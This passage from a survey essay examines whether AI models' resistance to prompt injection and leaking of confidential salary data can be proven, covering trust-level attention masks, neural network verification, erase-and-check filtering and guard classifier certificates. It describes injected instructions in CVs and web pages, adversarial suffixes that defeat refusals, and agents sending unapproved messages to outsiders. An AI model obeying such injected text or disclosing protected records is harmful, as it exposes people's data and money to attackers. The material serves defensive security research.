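Deeper in the network, each token's representation also depends on the text before it, and the overlap there is an assumption. Pant and colleagues support it with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used a different distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which rose from 0.61 between the two kinds of text at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the final layer. This distance can be small for two sets of points that lie close together without sharing any, so the measurement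 doesn't establish that the representations overlap. A token's position can also reveal its origin. If the staff assistant's system prompt always fills the first 400 tokens, everything after token 400 comes from elsewhere.

Pant and colleagues reply that a model could know the origin of every token and still let untrusted text affect its decisions. They argue from attention, which computes a weighted sum over tokens that can be split into a trusted part and an untrusted part. If the untrusted part always had zero weight, the model couldn't answer the user's question, so in any useful model some untrusted text enters the computation behind each decision. This is correct, but being exposed to untrusted text isn't in itself a fault, since a conventional payroll program also reads what the user types before deciding what to release.

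The last step is that a request has a practically unlimited number of encodings, but developers can train on only finitely many of them, so correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude from this that the equation fails for some pair of texts.

### What "cannot guarantee" leaves open

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the property might be true even if finite training can't certify it. A proof needn't examine every case, as with sums of even numbers, and a trained network is a fixed mathematical object that someone could analyse. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues make the more modest claim that no mechanism inside the shared network can *guarantee* the property. Their proof supports this only if the guarantee has to come from the training examples.

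The property is also very demanding. If a stray space raises the probability of a refusal from 99.90% to 99.91%, the equation fails, although no attacker gains anything. A model that refuses every base64 message but answers the same questions in plain English violates the property too, even if those refusals make the model safer.

A model can also satisfy the property and still be defenceless. Suppose the staff assistant obeys every instruction it finds in a CV, in every encoding. Equivalent texts then always lead to the same decision, as the equation requires, but the assistant gives the payroll to anyone whose CV asks for it. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement for agents and conclude from their theorem that nobody can perfectly prevent prompt injection. But preventing injection and satisfying the property are different things, so proving one impossible wouldn't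 prove the other impossible.

Their own experiment found no violation. They tried five known attack techniques on two small models with a financial-services prompt, and both models refused every time. The length and phrasing of the refusals changed, which they take as evidence that untrusted text reaches the computation, though they acknowledge that the decisions stayed the same. Better evidence comes from Andy Zou and co-authors, who in 2023 found strings of near-nonsense that turn refusals into compliance across several models. So real models do violate the property, which is a good reason not to trust them with sensitive tasks but doesn't prove that every model must violate it. Ball and co-authors (2025) argue from cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient external filter can catch every harmful prompt.

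### Masking attention by trust level

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that separate trusted from untrusted text by construction, such as those that use a separate network for each, a hard attention mask between them, or a program outside the model to make the decisions. Their argument is therefore best understood as a case for changing the architecture.

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, claims to do this for existing models without retraining. His method, Contextual Integrity Verification, gives each token one of five trust levels, which from highest to lowest are system prompt, user, tool, document and web. A cryptographic tag ties the token to its level, so an attacker can't relabel it. The method then changes attention, the step where a transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the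 results. Replacing a score with minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, so the model can't learn to get around the block.

Gupta's theorem states that a token's representation doesn't depend on tokens of lower trust. The proof goes layer by layer. At the start, each position holds only its own token. Only attention moves information between positions, and the mask blocks any movement from lower to higher trust. Information can't take an indirect route through a third token either, because some step on that route would have to go from lower to higher trust.

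However, the formula in the paper blocks the opposite direction from the one the theorem requires. It sets the score to minus infinity when the *reading* token has the lower trust, so web text can't read the system prompt, but the system prompt's tokens can read web text that comes before them.

Even with the mask reversed, the theorem doesn't cover the answer. The answer consists of newly generated tokens, and Gupta gives each of them the lowest trust level of anything that came before it. Once a web page is in the context, the answer has web-level trust, and the model may read everything while generating it, including any hidden instructions. In Gupta's own example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the model to end with a false message about administrator access. The theorem doesn't rule out that the model will obey. If the answer had user-level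 trust, the theorem would protect it, but then the model couldn't read the page it has to summarise.

The theorem proves that the system prompt's representation is protected, but that representation usually needs no protection. In a model that generates text, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because the system prompt comes first, a later web page can't change its representation even in an ordinary model.

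In Gupta's tests, none of 346 known attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half without the defence, but the response time doubled. The theorem doesn't extend this result to other prompts. He also reports replacing 20 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, and a single unmasked layer would let information through.

We can prove secrecy with a hard mask if it keeps every token of an answer to a contractor from attending to Ana's record, directly or through other tokens. All possible records must also have the same length, so that later tokens don't shift. The answer then has the same probabilities whatever she earns, and the salary equation holds exactly. The company could achieve the same by leaving the record out of the prompt. Prompt injection is harder because the assistant must use the CV without obeying it, and a mask can only allow or block access to the text.

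### Separation that the model learns

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) try to get around this by reducing the influence of untrusted text without cutting it off. They label each token as system prompt, model output, user input or untrusted data. They then add a bias to each attention score based on the two tokens' labels, and make it strongly negative where user or model tokens attend to untrusted data. They report near-zero attack success rates and call the design an architecture-level guarantee.

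But the number is finite, and training adjusts it. If it were −10, it would divide the weight of an untrusted token by e^10, or about 22,000, before the model scales the weights to add up to one. An attacker whose text raises the score by 10 would cancel the effect. The specification is also vague, because it forbids untrusted tokens from having "instruction-level influence" on the output but allows other influence, and the paper doesn't define the difference mathematically.

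The training examples that Zhang and colleagues used pose a further difficulty, because they label only the injected instruction as untrusted and treat the document around it as permitted. A real application receives a CV with no marking to show which sentence is the injection. It would have to label the whole CV as untrusted, and the assistant might then struggle to use it.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer control. A transformer runs many attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and the method scales each head's attention to trusted and untrusted text by its own set of factors between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only these factors, of which there are 46,080 for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. After training, most heads attend less to untrusted text, but some attend more. These heads seem to help the model recognise injections.

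They tested the method against an attacker model that learns by trial and error to write injections. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the best attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with SecAlign, a leading training-based defence, and 10% with the new method. Attackers with full access to the network still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation. The loss of usefulness was mostly small, though on one set of agent tasks Llama 3.3 completed 18% with the method, compared with 34% without it.

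This is good progress for a defence, but it doesn't bring a proof any closer. The factors never reach zero, so untrusted text always has some influence, and Shilov and colleagues write that no finite evaluation can establish security. Pant and colleagues are more hopeful about ASIDE, a design that rotates the representations of untrusted tokens so that attackers can't forge the label. But an unforgeable label doesn't by itself stop an attack, because the model must still learn what to do with it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this task as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". In Shilov and colleagues' tests, the ASIDE version of GPT-OSS-20B almost completely lost the ability to call tools.

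Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would remain open to some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps the two apart, and adds that hostile data could still end up in the arguments of a tool call. For example, an invoice with the attacker's bank account number contains no instruction, but an assistant that pays it sends the money to the attacker.

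Strict separation would also prevent some useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change what an agent does, because the agent learns how to use the tool from it. They compare this with programs that load plug-ins while running. Whether a new instruction is welcome depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

### Two situations that look the same

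Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build on this point in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It is unrelated to Gupta's mask, despite the similar name. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. For example, it is appropriate to tell Ana's bank her salary if she has asked for this, but not if the bank is merely curious.

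Suppose the staff assistant can email salary statements, and it receives this message from Ana's address: "I'm applying for a mortgage. Please send my salary statement to my bank at the address below." The assistant should send the statement if Ana wrote the message, but not if a thief who has taken over her mailbox wrote the same words and gave his own address.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's short proof starts from the fact that the assistant has the same information in both situations, so it sends the statement with the same probability p in both. Its chance of wrongly helping the thief is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing Ana is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, lowering p from 90% to 10% makes the assistant less likely to help the thief but raises its chance of refusing Ana from 10% to 90%. Better training can't change this, because the information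 needed to tell the two situations apart isn't in the prompt.

They acknowledge that such a pair of situations need not exist in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If Ana has to confirm the request in the payroll portal with a code from her phone, and the thief has access only to her mailbox, the assistant can tell the two cases apart. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents act more independently, because attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them. This forecast is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

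The original salary rule mostly avoids the problem. The contractor's role comes from the login, so typing "I'm an HR manager" doesn't change it. The problem returns if the company allows exceptions that are recorded only in emails, such as a note that a contractor is standing in for a manager this week. If the company records the exception in its HR system, the assistant can check it there.

The theorem also permits an assistant that never sends a statement, but such an assistant, though provably safe from this attack, is useless to Ana. The theorem rules out an assistant that is right in both situations. A human clerk with the same email would face the same choice, as would a program that received the request on a form with tick boxes. The difficulty is a lack of evidence, and natural language makes it worse mainly because anyone can add an unsupported claim to a text.

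Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether existing filters notice such claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for injections, did about as well as guessing. A filter trained on such emails could probably learn to spot claims of authority, but it couldn't learn from the email alone which claims are true.

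### One rule, eight policies

An assistant that could verify every fact would still have to interpret its rule correctly. Suppose the company adds this sentence to the system prompt: "Managers may see salaries and appraisals from the past year unless they are confidential."

The sentence doesn't specify whether managers may see everyone's records or only their own team's. "From the past year" may apply to appraisals alone or to salaries as well. "Confidential" may mean that HR has labeled the record confidential or that the employee has asked HR to keep it private. Each of these points has two readings, so the sentence could describe any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

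Ben, a manager, asks what Ana earned three years ago. She isn't on his team, the record has no label, and she has asked HR to keep it private. Only one of the eight policies lets him see it:

allow(m, x) if manager(m) and not labelled(x) and (salary(x) or (appraisal(x) and age(x) ≤ 1 year))

Here m is the person asking, x is the record, and age(x) is the time since the period it covers. A program can evaluate every term. A proof that the assistant obeys this policy would be correct, but Ana would still have good reason to complain if the company meant one of the others.

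The company can choose one reading, as programmers do whenever they turn a written policy into code, though people and models make mistakes in that translation. Or it can let managers see only what all eight policies allow, namely records from the past year about their own team that have no label and that nobody has asked to keep private. A proof for this stricter policy would rule out disclosures forbidden under any of the eight, but the assistant would refuse some requests unnecessarily. The proof also wouldn't cover readings that nobody has thought of, and this approach doesn't help with a rule that *requires* the assistant to disclose something.

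Instructions can also be ambiguous in what they leave out. If a user tells an agent what it may do, the agent must decide whether everything else is forbidden. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests, one within the agent's permission and one for an unapproved message to an outsider. When the user had described only the permitted actions, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. The clearer rule prevented most of the errors, but it didn't make any model's compliance provable.

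The meaning of "confidential" is harder to settle when the word describes what an answer may reveal. Several formal definitions exist, including noninterference, and the main difficulty is choosing among them. Fairoze, Garg and Lu (2026), in *Can Your LLM Keep a Secret?*, treat secrecy as a game, as cryptographers do. A defender puts a secret in a prompt with instructions to protect it, and an attacker tries to extract it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* uses a related game in which the attacker asks k questions, reads the ordinary answers and then infers something about the secret.

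Whether the assistant keeps a salary confidential depends heavily on how many questions an attacker can ask. In the earlier example, refusals begin with "Unfortunately" in 30% of runs for one salary and 34% for the other. If nothing else about the answers differs, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.04. An attacker who thinks both salaries equally likely and asks once will guess wrong with probability (1 − 0.04)/2, or 48%, barely better than a coin toss. After two thousand questions, the attacker will usually be right. The assistant therefore meets a definition of confidentiality that allows one question and a small advantage, but not one that allows thousands of questions. The company has to choose the number, probably by estimating how many questions a contractor could ask before anyone noticed.

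People disagree about what "harmful" means as well as where its threshold lies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that norms vary between cultures and organisations, and that reasonable people dispute them. Their theorem takes the norm as given. A company could likewise define harm as a list of forbidden actions, such as sending a salary to an outside address, and look for a proof that the assistant never performs them. But no proof could establish that the list contains everything the company's employees would call harmful.

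## The view that the neural network can be verified

Another approach is to prove properties of the network itself, as mathematicians do for other functions. They already do this for small networks, with proofs that cover infinitely many inputs at once. A company would need a proof of that kind to show that its staff assistant obeys the salary rule whatever a contractor types.

Nobody seems to claim that current methods can verify a large language model. Researchers who favour this approach hope to scale the methods up eventually, or to verify a smaller network that stands in front of the model, such as a guard classifier.

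### Proofs for a whole region of inputs

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. For an image classifier, the region might be every picture that differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most one brightness step in each pixel, and the condition might be that the network still classifies the picture as a stop sign.

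A toy network is enough to explain the main methods. It takes one number, x, and has two ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose we want to prove that this sum never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

One method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. We use it to search for a counterexample, an x between −1 and 1 for which the result is greater than 1. Each neuron is either on or off, and once the solver fixes which, the network becomes simple arithmetic. If only the first neuron is on, the result is x, and if only the second is on, the result is −x. Neither can exceed 1 in this region. The two neurons can't both be on, because x and −x can't both be positive, and if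 both are off, the result is 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the region.

Verifying a neural network is hard because the number of cases can double with each neuron. In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors applied a solver called Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons, but those neurons allow about 10^90 combinations of on and off. Reluplex could rule out most combinations without trying them, but some proofs still took days and others never finished.

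Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by calculating, layer by layer, a range that each neuron's output must stay within. The simplest form uses intervals. In the toy network, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove that the sum stays below 1, because intervals don't capture that the two neurons can't both be large for the same x.

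Methods in the CROWN family account for this by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels the x and gives exactly 1, which proves the property without considering any cases.

The lines are still only approximations. At x = 0 the network's true result is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 1, and a further layer would have to use this wider range. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the region at x = 0. In each half, both neurons follow a straight line exactly. This method, called branch and bound, brings back the doubling, but only where a split is needed.

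Methods like these are sound because their bounds on the network's outputs may be too wide but never too narrow. If every output within the bounds meets the condition, so does the network. If some outputs don't, the network may still meet it, and the verifier has to split the problem further or stop without an answer.

### Depth and attention

Bounds loosen as they pass through a network, since each layer starts from the exaggerated range of the one before. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, give the width of interval bounds as proportional to

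d · ε · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

Here d is the number of inputs, ε is how far each input may move, and ‖W_i‖ measures how much layer i can stretch its input. If every layer can double its input, 12 layers multiply the width of the bounds by about 4,000, and 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.3 70B, multiply it by more than 10^24. Bounds that wide prove nothing because they allow every possible output. CROWN's lines slow this growth but don't stop it, because they preserve only some cancellations.

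Transformers are even harder to verify because attention multiplies together two quantities that both change with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. To compute how much one token attends to another, the network takes a list of numbers q from the first token and a list k from the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain why multiplying two variables leads to loose bounds. Suppose q and k are numbers between −1 and 1. Their product qk forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier has to cover with a plane. The leading earlier method always uses the plane q − k + 1 as its upper bound. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1, but the plane gives 3. A second plane, −q + k + 1, is exact there but gives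 3 at the opposite corner, q = −1 and k = 1, where the first plane is exact.

Taking whichever plane is lower at each point would give a tighter bound, but the result has a crease, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu and colleagues instead use the fact that the smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). This turns the crease into a ReLU neuron, for which good line bounds already exist. They ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text and got tighter bounds on most of them, but the method took more computing time. They still describe the verification of transformers as being "at a very early stage".

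After computing these scores, attention applies softmax, so raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token. A verifier that bounds each weight separately does not account for this. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the exact worst case when each score may vary within its own interval. In that worst case, every score is at one end of its interval, which for 20 tokens leaves about a million combinations. The paper also proves that once the tokens are sorted by how much each would raise the result, only about as many combinations as there are tokens can be the worst. No method can get a tighter bound from the intervals alone, so any further improvement would need information about how the scores vary together. The tests used small attention models that classify images.

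### The largest networks so far

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and settled 56 fewer.

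Researchers have made considerable progress on ACAS Xu. Proofs that could once take days now have to finish in under two minutes to count in the competition. However, a score of 94% partly reflects the choice of problems, because the contestants propose them and have an interest in choosing ones that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Its 18 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The transformer benchmark uses much smaller models, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team shrank these models because transformers are so hard to verify, and the small versions classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million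 parameters, some of which use transformer designs, but only five input numbers vary. The text benchmark, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

Outside the competition, Deshmukh and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to a network of 105.8 million parameters that plans aircraft cargo. They verified it on four of ten sample problems and found counterexamples on the other six. The evidence is modest, because the network isn't a transformer and the preprint grew out of a hackathon, but it suggests that parameter count alone isn't the obstacle.

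*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a real language model. It tests whether GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token under every sufficiently small change to the numbers that represent the prompt. For changes of up to 0.002, 40% of 50 samples pass. But the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor that the experimenters chose by trial. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the experimenters found no false certificates in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence but not a strict proof, because the verifier's soundness depends on a factor chosen this way.

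| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP text classifiers | about 4,000 | in VNN-COMP 2026 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | in VNN-COMP 2026 |
| Cargo planner (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 105.8 million | 4 of 10 problems verified |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 40% of samples, with a safety factor chosen by trial |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | in VNN-COMP 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | for comparison |

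Llama 3.3 is about 500 times as large as VGG-16 and about 900,000 times as large as the competition's small vision transformers. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish the models' sizes. Verifiers may soon handle larger transformers, since Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. But the proofs in this table are also narrow, because each covers only small changes to one input and, for a language model, the choice of one token.

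Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually reduces accuracy. The competition includes six networks trained this way, which its report describes as state of the art. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, classifies 85% correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%. α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% of that network's answers against changes of two brightness steps, and on 14% of images it ran for 1,000 seconds without a result. For changes of eight steps, the accuracy of such networks falls to about 58%. Even if someone found a way to train a large language model like this, a company would be unlikely to accept a similar loss in its assistant.

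### Proofs from a network's mechanism

A proof might be shorter if its author understood how the network works. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million lists (64^4). If an analyst discovers that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check roughly 4,000 pairs of numbers, to confirm that the larger one always attracts more attention, and 64 single numbers, to confirm that the network copies each correctly. It must also show that nothing else in the network can change the result.

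That last step is the difficult one because a trained network contains many small effects that have no neat explanation, and the proof has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction at once. Gross and co-authors compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. But they identified the errors from these unexplained effects, which compound from one step to the next, as a key obstacle.

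This approach addresses the problem of scale more directly than faster computers would, because the length of the proof depends on the explanation and not on the number of inputs. For the staff assistant, though, the proof would require an accurate enough explanation of how a large model decides whether to obey a sentence about salaries, and no one has published anything close to that.

### No small changes in text

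Most of these proofs are about small numerical changes to the input. This makes sense for images, because nobody can see the difference between a brightness of 120 and 121, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. Text has no equivalent, since "Do not send the payroll" and "Do now send the payroll" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings. Token numbers are only labels, so token 5,001 may have nothing to do with token 5,000.

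A transformer converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that can change gradually. A verifier can therefore prove that the output stays the same for every point within some distance of a token's embedding. If the distance is small, the region probably contains no other token, so the proof covers no other prompt that a user could type. If the distance is large, the region may contain words with a different meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a proof protects against attackers who swap words for synonyms, but it covers only synonyms whose embeddings fall inside the region.

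The safeNLP benchmark uses many variants of a sentence with the same meaning, produced by adding typing errors, changing words and having a language model paraphrase it. Each variant is converted into a point with 30 coordinates, and the verifier must show that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box containing all these points. This ties the region to meaning much better than a fixed distance does, but a new paraphrase may land outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the larger network that turned the sentences into numbers.

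Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an ordinary sentence. Someone who alters a photo to fool a classifier usually wants the change to be invisible, but the contractor who wants Ana's salary doesn't care how odd the message looks, as long as the assistant answers it. A proof about all messages near "What does Ana earn?" would leave out many of the methods attackers use, such as role-play and other languages.

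Verifiers can sometimes cover every input if each input consists of few enough numbers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition requires control systems to satisfy a safety property in every state they can be in, but each state consists of only two to six numbers. A message of 1,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, consists of about four million numbers.

The salary equation avoids part of this difficulty because only Ana's salary varies for a fixed message, so nobody has to define what counts as a similar text. The property compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's specifications couldn't express until the new format arrived in 2026. A verifier might one day use this format to check a small model's next token for one message. To cover all messages, it would again have to deal with the four million numbers.

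### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to certify text without bounds or embeddings. The method is meant to stop attacks like those of Zou and co-authors, which add a string of near-nonsense to a harmful request. Such strings can also fool a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In the paper's tests, adding 12 well-chosen tokens was enough to make one filter label every harmful prompt as safe.

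The erase-and-check method runs a filter on the full prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure, until it has erased d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt. Suppose the filter recognises "List all salaries" as forbidden, and a contractor adds five tokens to the end that stop the filter from recognising it. After five erasures, the text is "List all salaries" again, and the filter catches it.

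The contractor can't prevent this by choosing the five tokens more cleverly, because the method removes them whatever they are. With d = 20, the guarantee covers every possible ending of up to 20 tokens after only 21 runs of the filter. The filter can be a network of any size, since the proof uses nothing about how it works. Kumar and colleagues state the result as

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens

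P is a harmful prompt drawn from some collection, α is whatever the attacker adds, and E is the average. Each function returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". In words, erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the altered prompts as the filter does of the originals.

The certificate is therefore only as good as the filter. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts, because Llama 2 recognised 92% of them in their original form. An attacker who uses one of the other 8% gets past the filter without adding anything to the prompt. A small classifier based on the language model DistilBERT and trained for the purpose caught all 120 of its test prompts. But a filter that misses one harmful prompt in fifty would have about a 9% chance of catching 120 in a row, and attackers can write prompts unlike any in the test.

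The guarantee also covers only added tokens. A contractor who asks for "everyone's monthly pay" instead of "all salaries" has written a new prompt, and the theorem does not cover it unless the filter also recognises that wording. The same applies to a translation or a request hidden in a story. Kumar and colleagues leave such attacks, which change the original prompt, for future work.

If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the method must try erasing every possible combination. For a message of 30 tokens with up to three erased, this means

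1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

versions, counting the message itself. With up to six erased, the number is 768,212, and for a CV of 1,000 tokens with up to three erased, it is about 167 million. In their experiments with the DistilBERT filter, the average time per prompt grew from a third of a second for two erased tokens to 28 seconds for six. Checking a random 30% of the versions caught over 90% of attacks on the ends of prompts, but without any guarantee.

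Checking more versions also causes more false alarms, because a harmless message can contain a harmful one. Erasing the first word of "Never list all salaries" leaves a forbidden request. Kumar and colleagues found few such errors on their own test prompts. Their method accepted about 97% to 98% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. HR staff who write about the salary rule itself would probably set off more false alarms.

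A month later, Alexander Robey and co-authors proposed SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination. But its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once enough of its characters change. That was true of the near-nonsense strings of the time, but is less plausible for an attack written in ordinary sentences.

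### Certificates for guard classifiers

The quality of such a defence depends on its filter, so a proof about the filter would be useful. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempt this for three guard classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, that they trained to detect toxic text. They avoid loose bounds by verifying only the last step of each classifier. Each classifier turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers x, computes a weighted sum z = w·x + b, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, which always rises as z rises. If the score is above a threshold, the guard labels the prompt harmful.

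Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known harmful prompts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. They then asked whether the score stays above the threshold everywhere in the box. Because the last step is a weighted sum, they can find the worst point directly. If a weight is positive, the lowest value of that coordinate is worst, and if it is negative, the highest is. The smallest possible sum is

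z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the box in dimension i. The calculation is exact and needs only one pass through the list.

For example, suppose the classifier uses two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, and the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first dimension and from 0 to 3 in the second. The worst point is (1, 3), where the sum is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. The sigmoid of −1 is about 0.27, so with a threshold of one half, the guard would label a prompt at this point as safe, so the box fails. If the second dimension ran only from 0 to 1.5, the smallest sum would be 0.5, the score would be at least 0.62, and the whole box would pass.

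Kezins and colleagues tested three guard classifiers, and every box failed for all three, including when they replaced the single box with several smaller ones around clusters of similar prompts. They conclude that all three classifiers have provable safety holes.

But a box can fail even if no text reaches the failing point. Suppose the box in the example came from two harmful prompts, at (1, 0) and (2, 3). Their sums are 2 and 1, so the guard catches both. The worst point, (1, 3), combines the first coordinate of one prompt with the second of the other, and there may be no prompt at that point. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the points as tightly as possible, which would solve it in this example. With thousands of dimensions, however, the box still has corners far from any real prompt. They acknowledge that they can't turn the failing points back into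 text.

The experimenters' evidence that the holes are real comes from ordinary testing. They ran the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful prompts, and the guards missed some that scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below every threshold. Any box that contains such a prompt must fail, so the calculation adds little. It would have been more useful if a box had passed, because that would prove that the guard catches every prompt inside the box.

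Even a box that passes verification helps only if new harmful prompts fall inside it. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful prompts and checked how many of 100 others fell inside them. For Llama-3.1-8B, 23% fell inside the single box, and at most 28% did when several boxes were used. Yet this classifier was the most accurate of the three and caught all 100 harmful prompts in an ordinary test. It seems to spread harmful prompts too widely for a box to enclose them neatly.

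They also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each distribution the guard would label harmful. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. With a lower, more cautious threshold, it rose to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, while Llama's threshold and result stayed the same. However, at the cautious thresholds, the BERT guard wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts and the GPT-2 guard wrongly flagged 83.

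These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but the distributions may not describe real prompts well. At the normal threshold, BERT caught 86% of harmful prompts in the ordinary test, compared with the calculated 55%, and Llama caught 100%, compared with 80%. The calculation also assumes that prompts are drawn at random from a bell curve, which is not how attackers choose them.

The certificates cover only what happens after the transformer has turned the text into numbers. An attacker's extra tokens take effect earlier, inside the transformer, by moving a harmful prompt to a point that the guard classifies as safe. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this part unverified. Verifying it would mean calculating where every altered version of a prompt could land, which requires propagating bounds through all the attention layers of an eight-billion-parameter model.

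## The view that the chance of a violation can be bounded

Almost any behaviour of a language model has a non-zero probability, so an assistant with Ana's salary in its context nearly always has some chance of disclosing it. The claim that it never will is therefore usually false, and so unprovable. Some researchers instead try to prove the weaker claim that the probability of a violation is below a stated number.

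Security already relies on claims like this. Someone who guesses a 128-bit encryption key at random has less than a 1 in 10^38 chance of succeeding. People accept this risk because it is tiny and stays the same whoever does the guessing. A bound on the staff assistant would have to meet both conditions to be as useful.

### The tree of possible answers

For a fixed prompt, the possible answers form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. Adding up the probabilities of all forbidden answers would give the exact chance of a violation, but the tree is far too large for that. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) explores only part of the tree and puts bounds on the rest.

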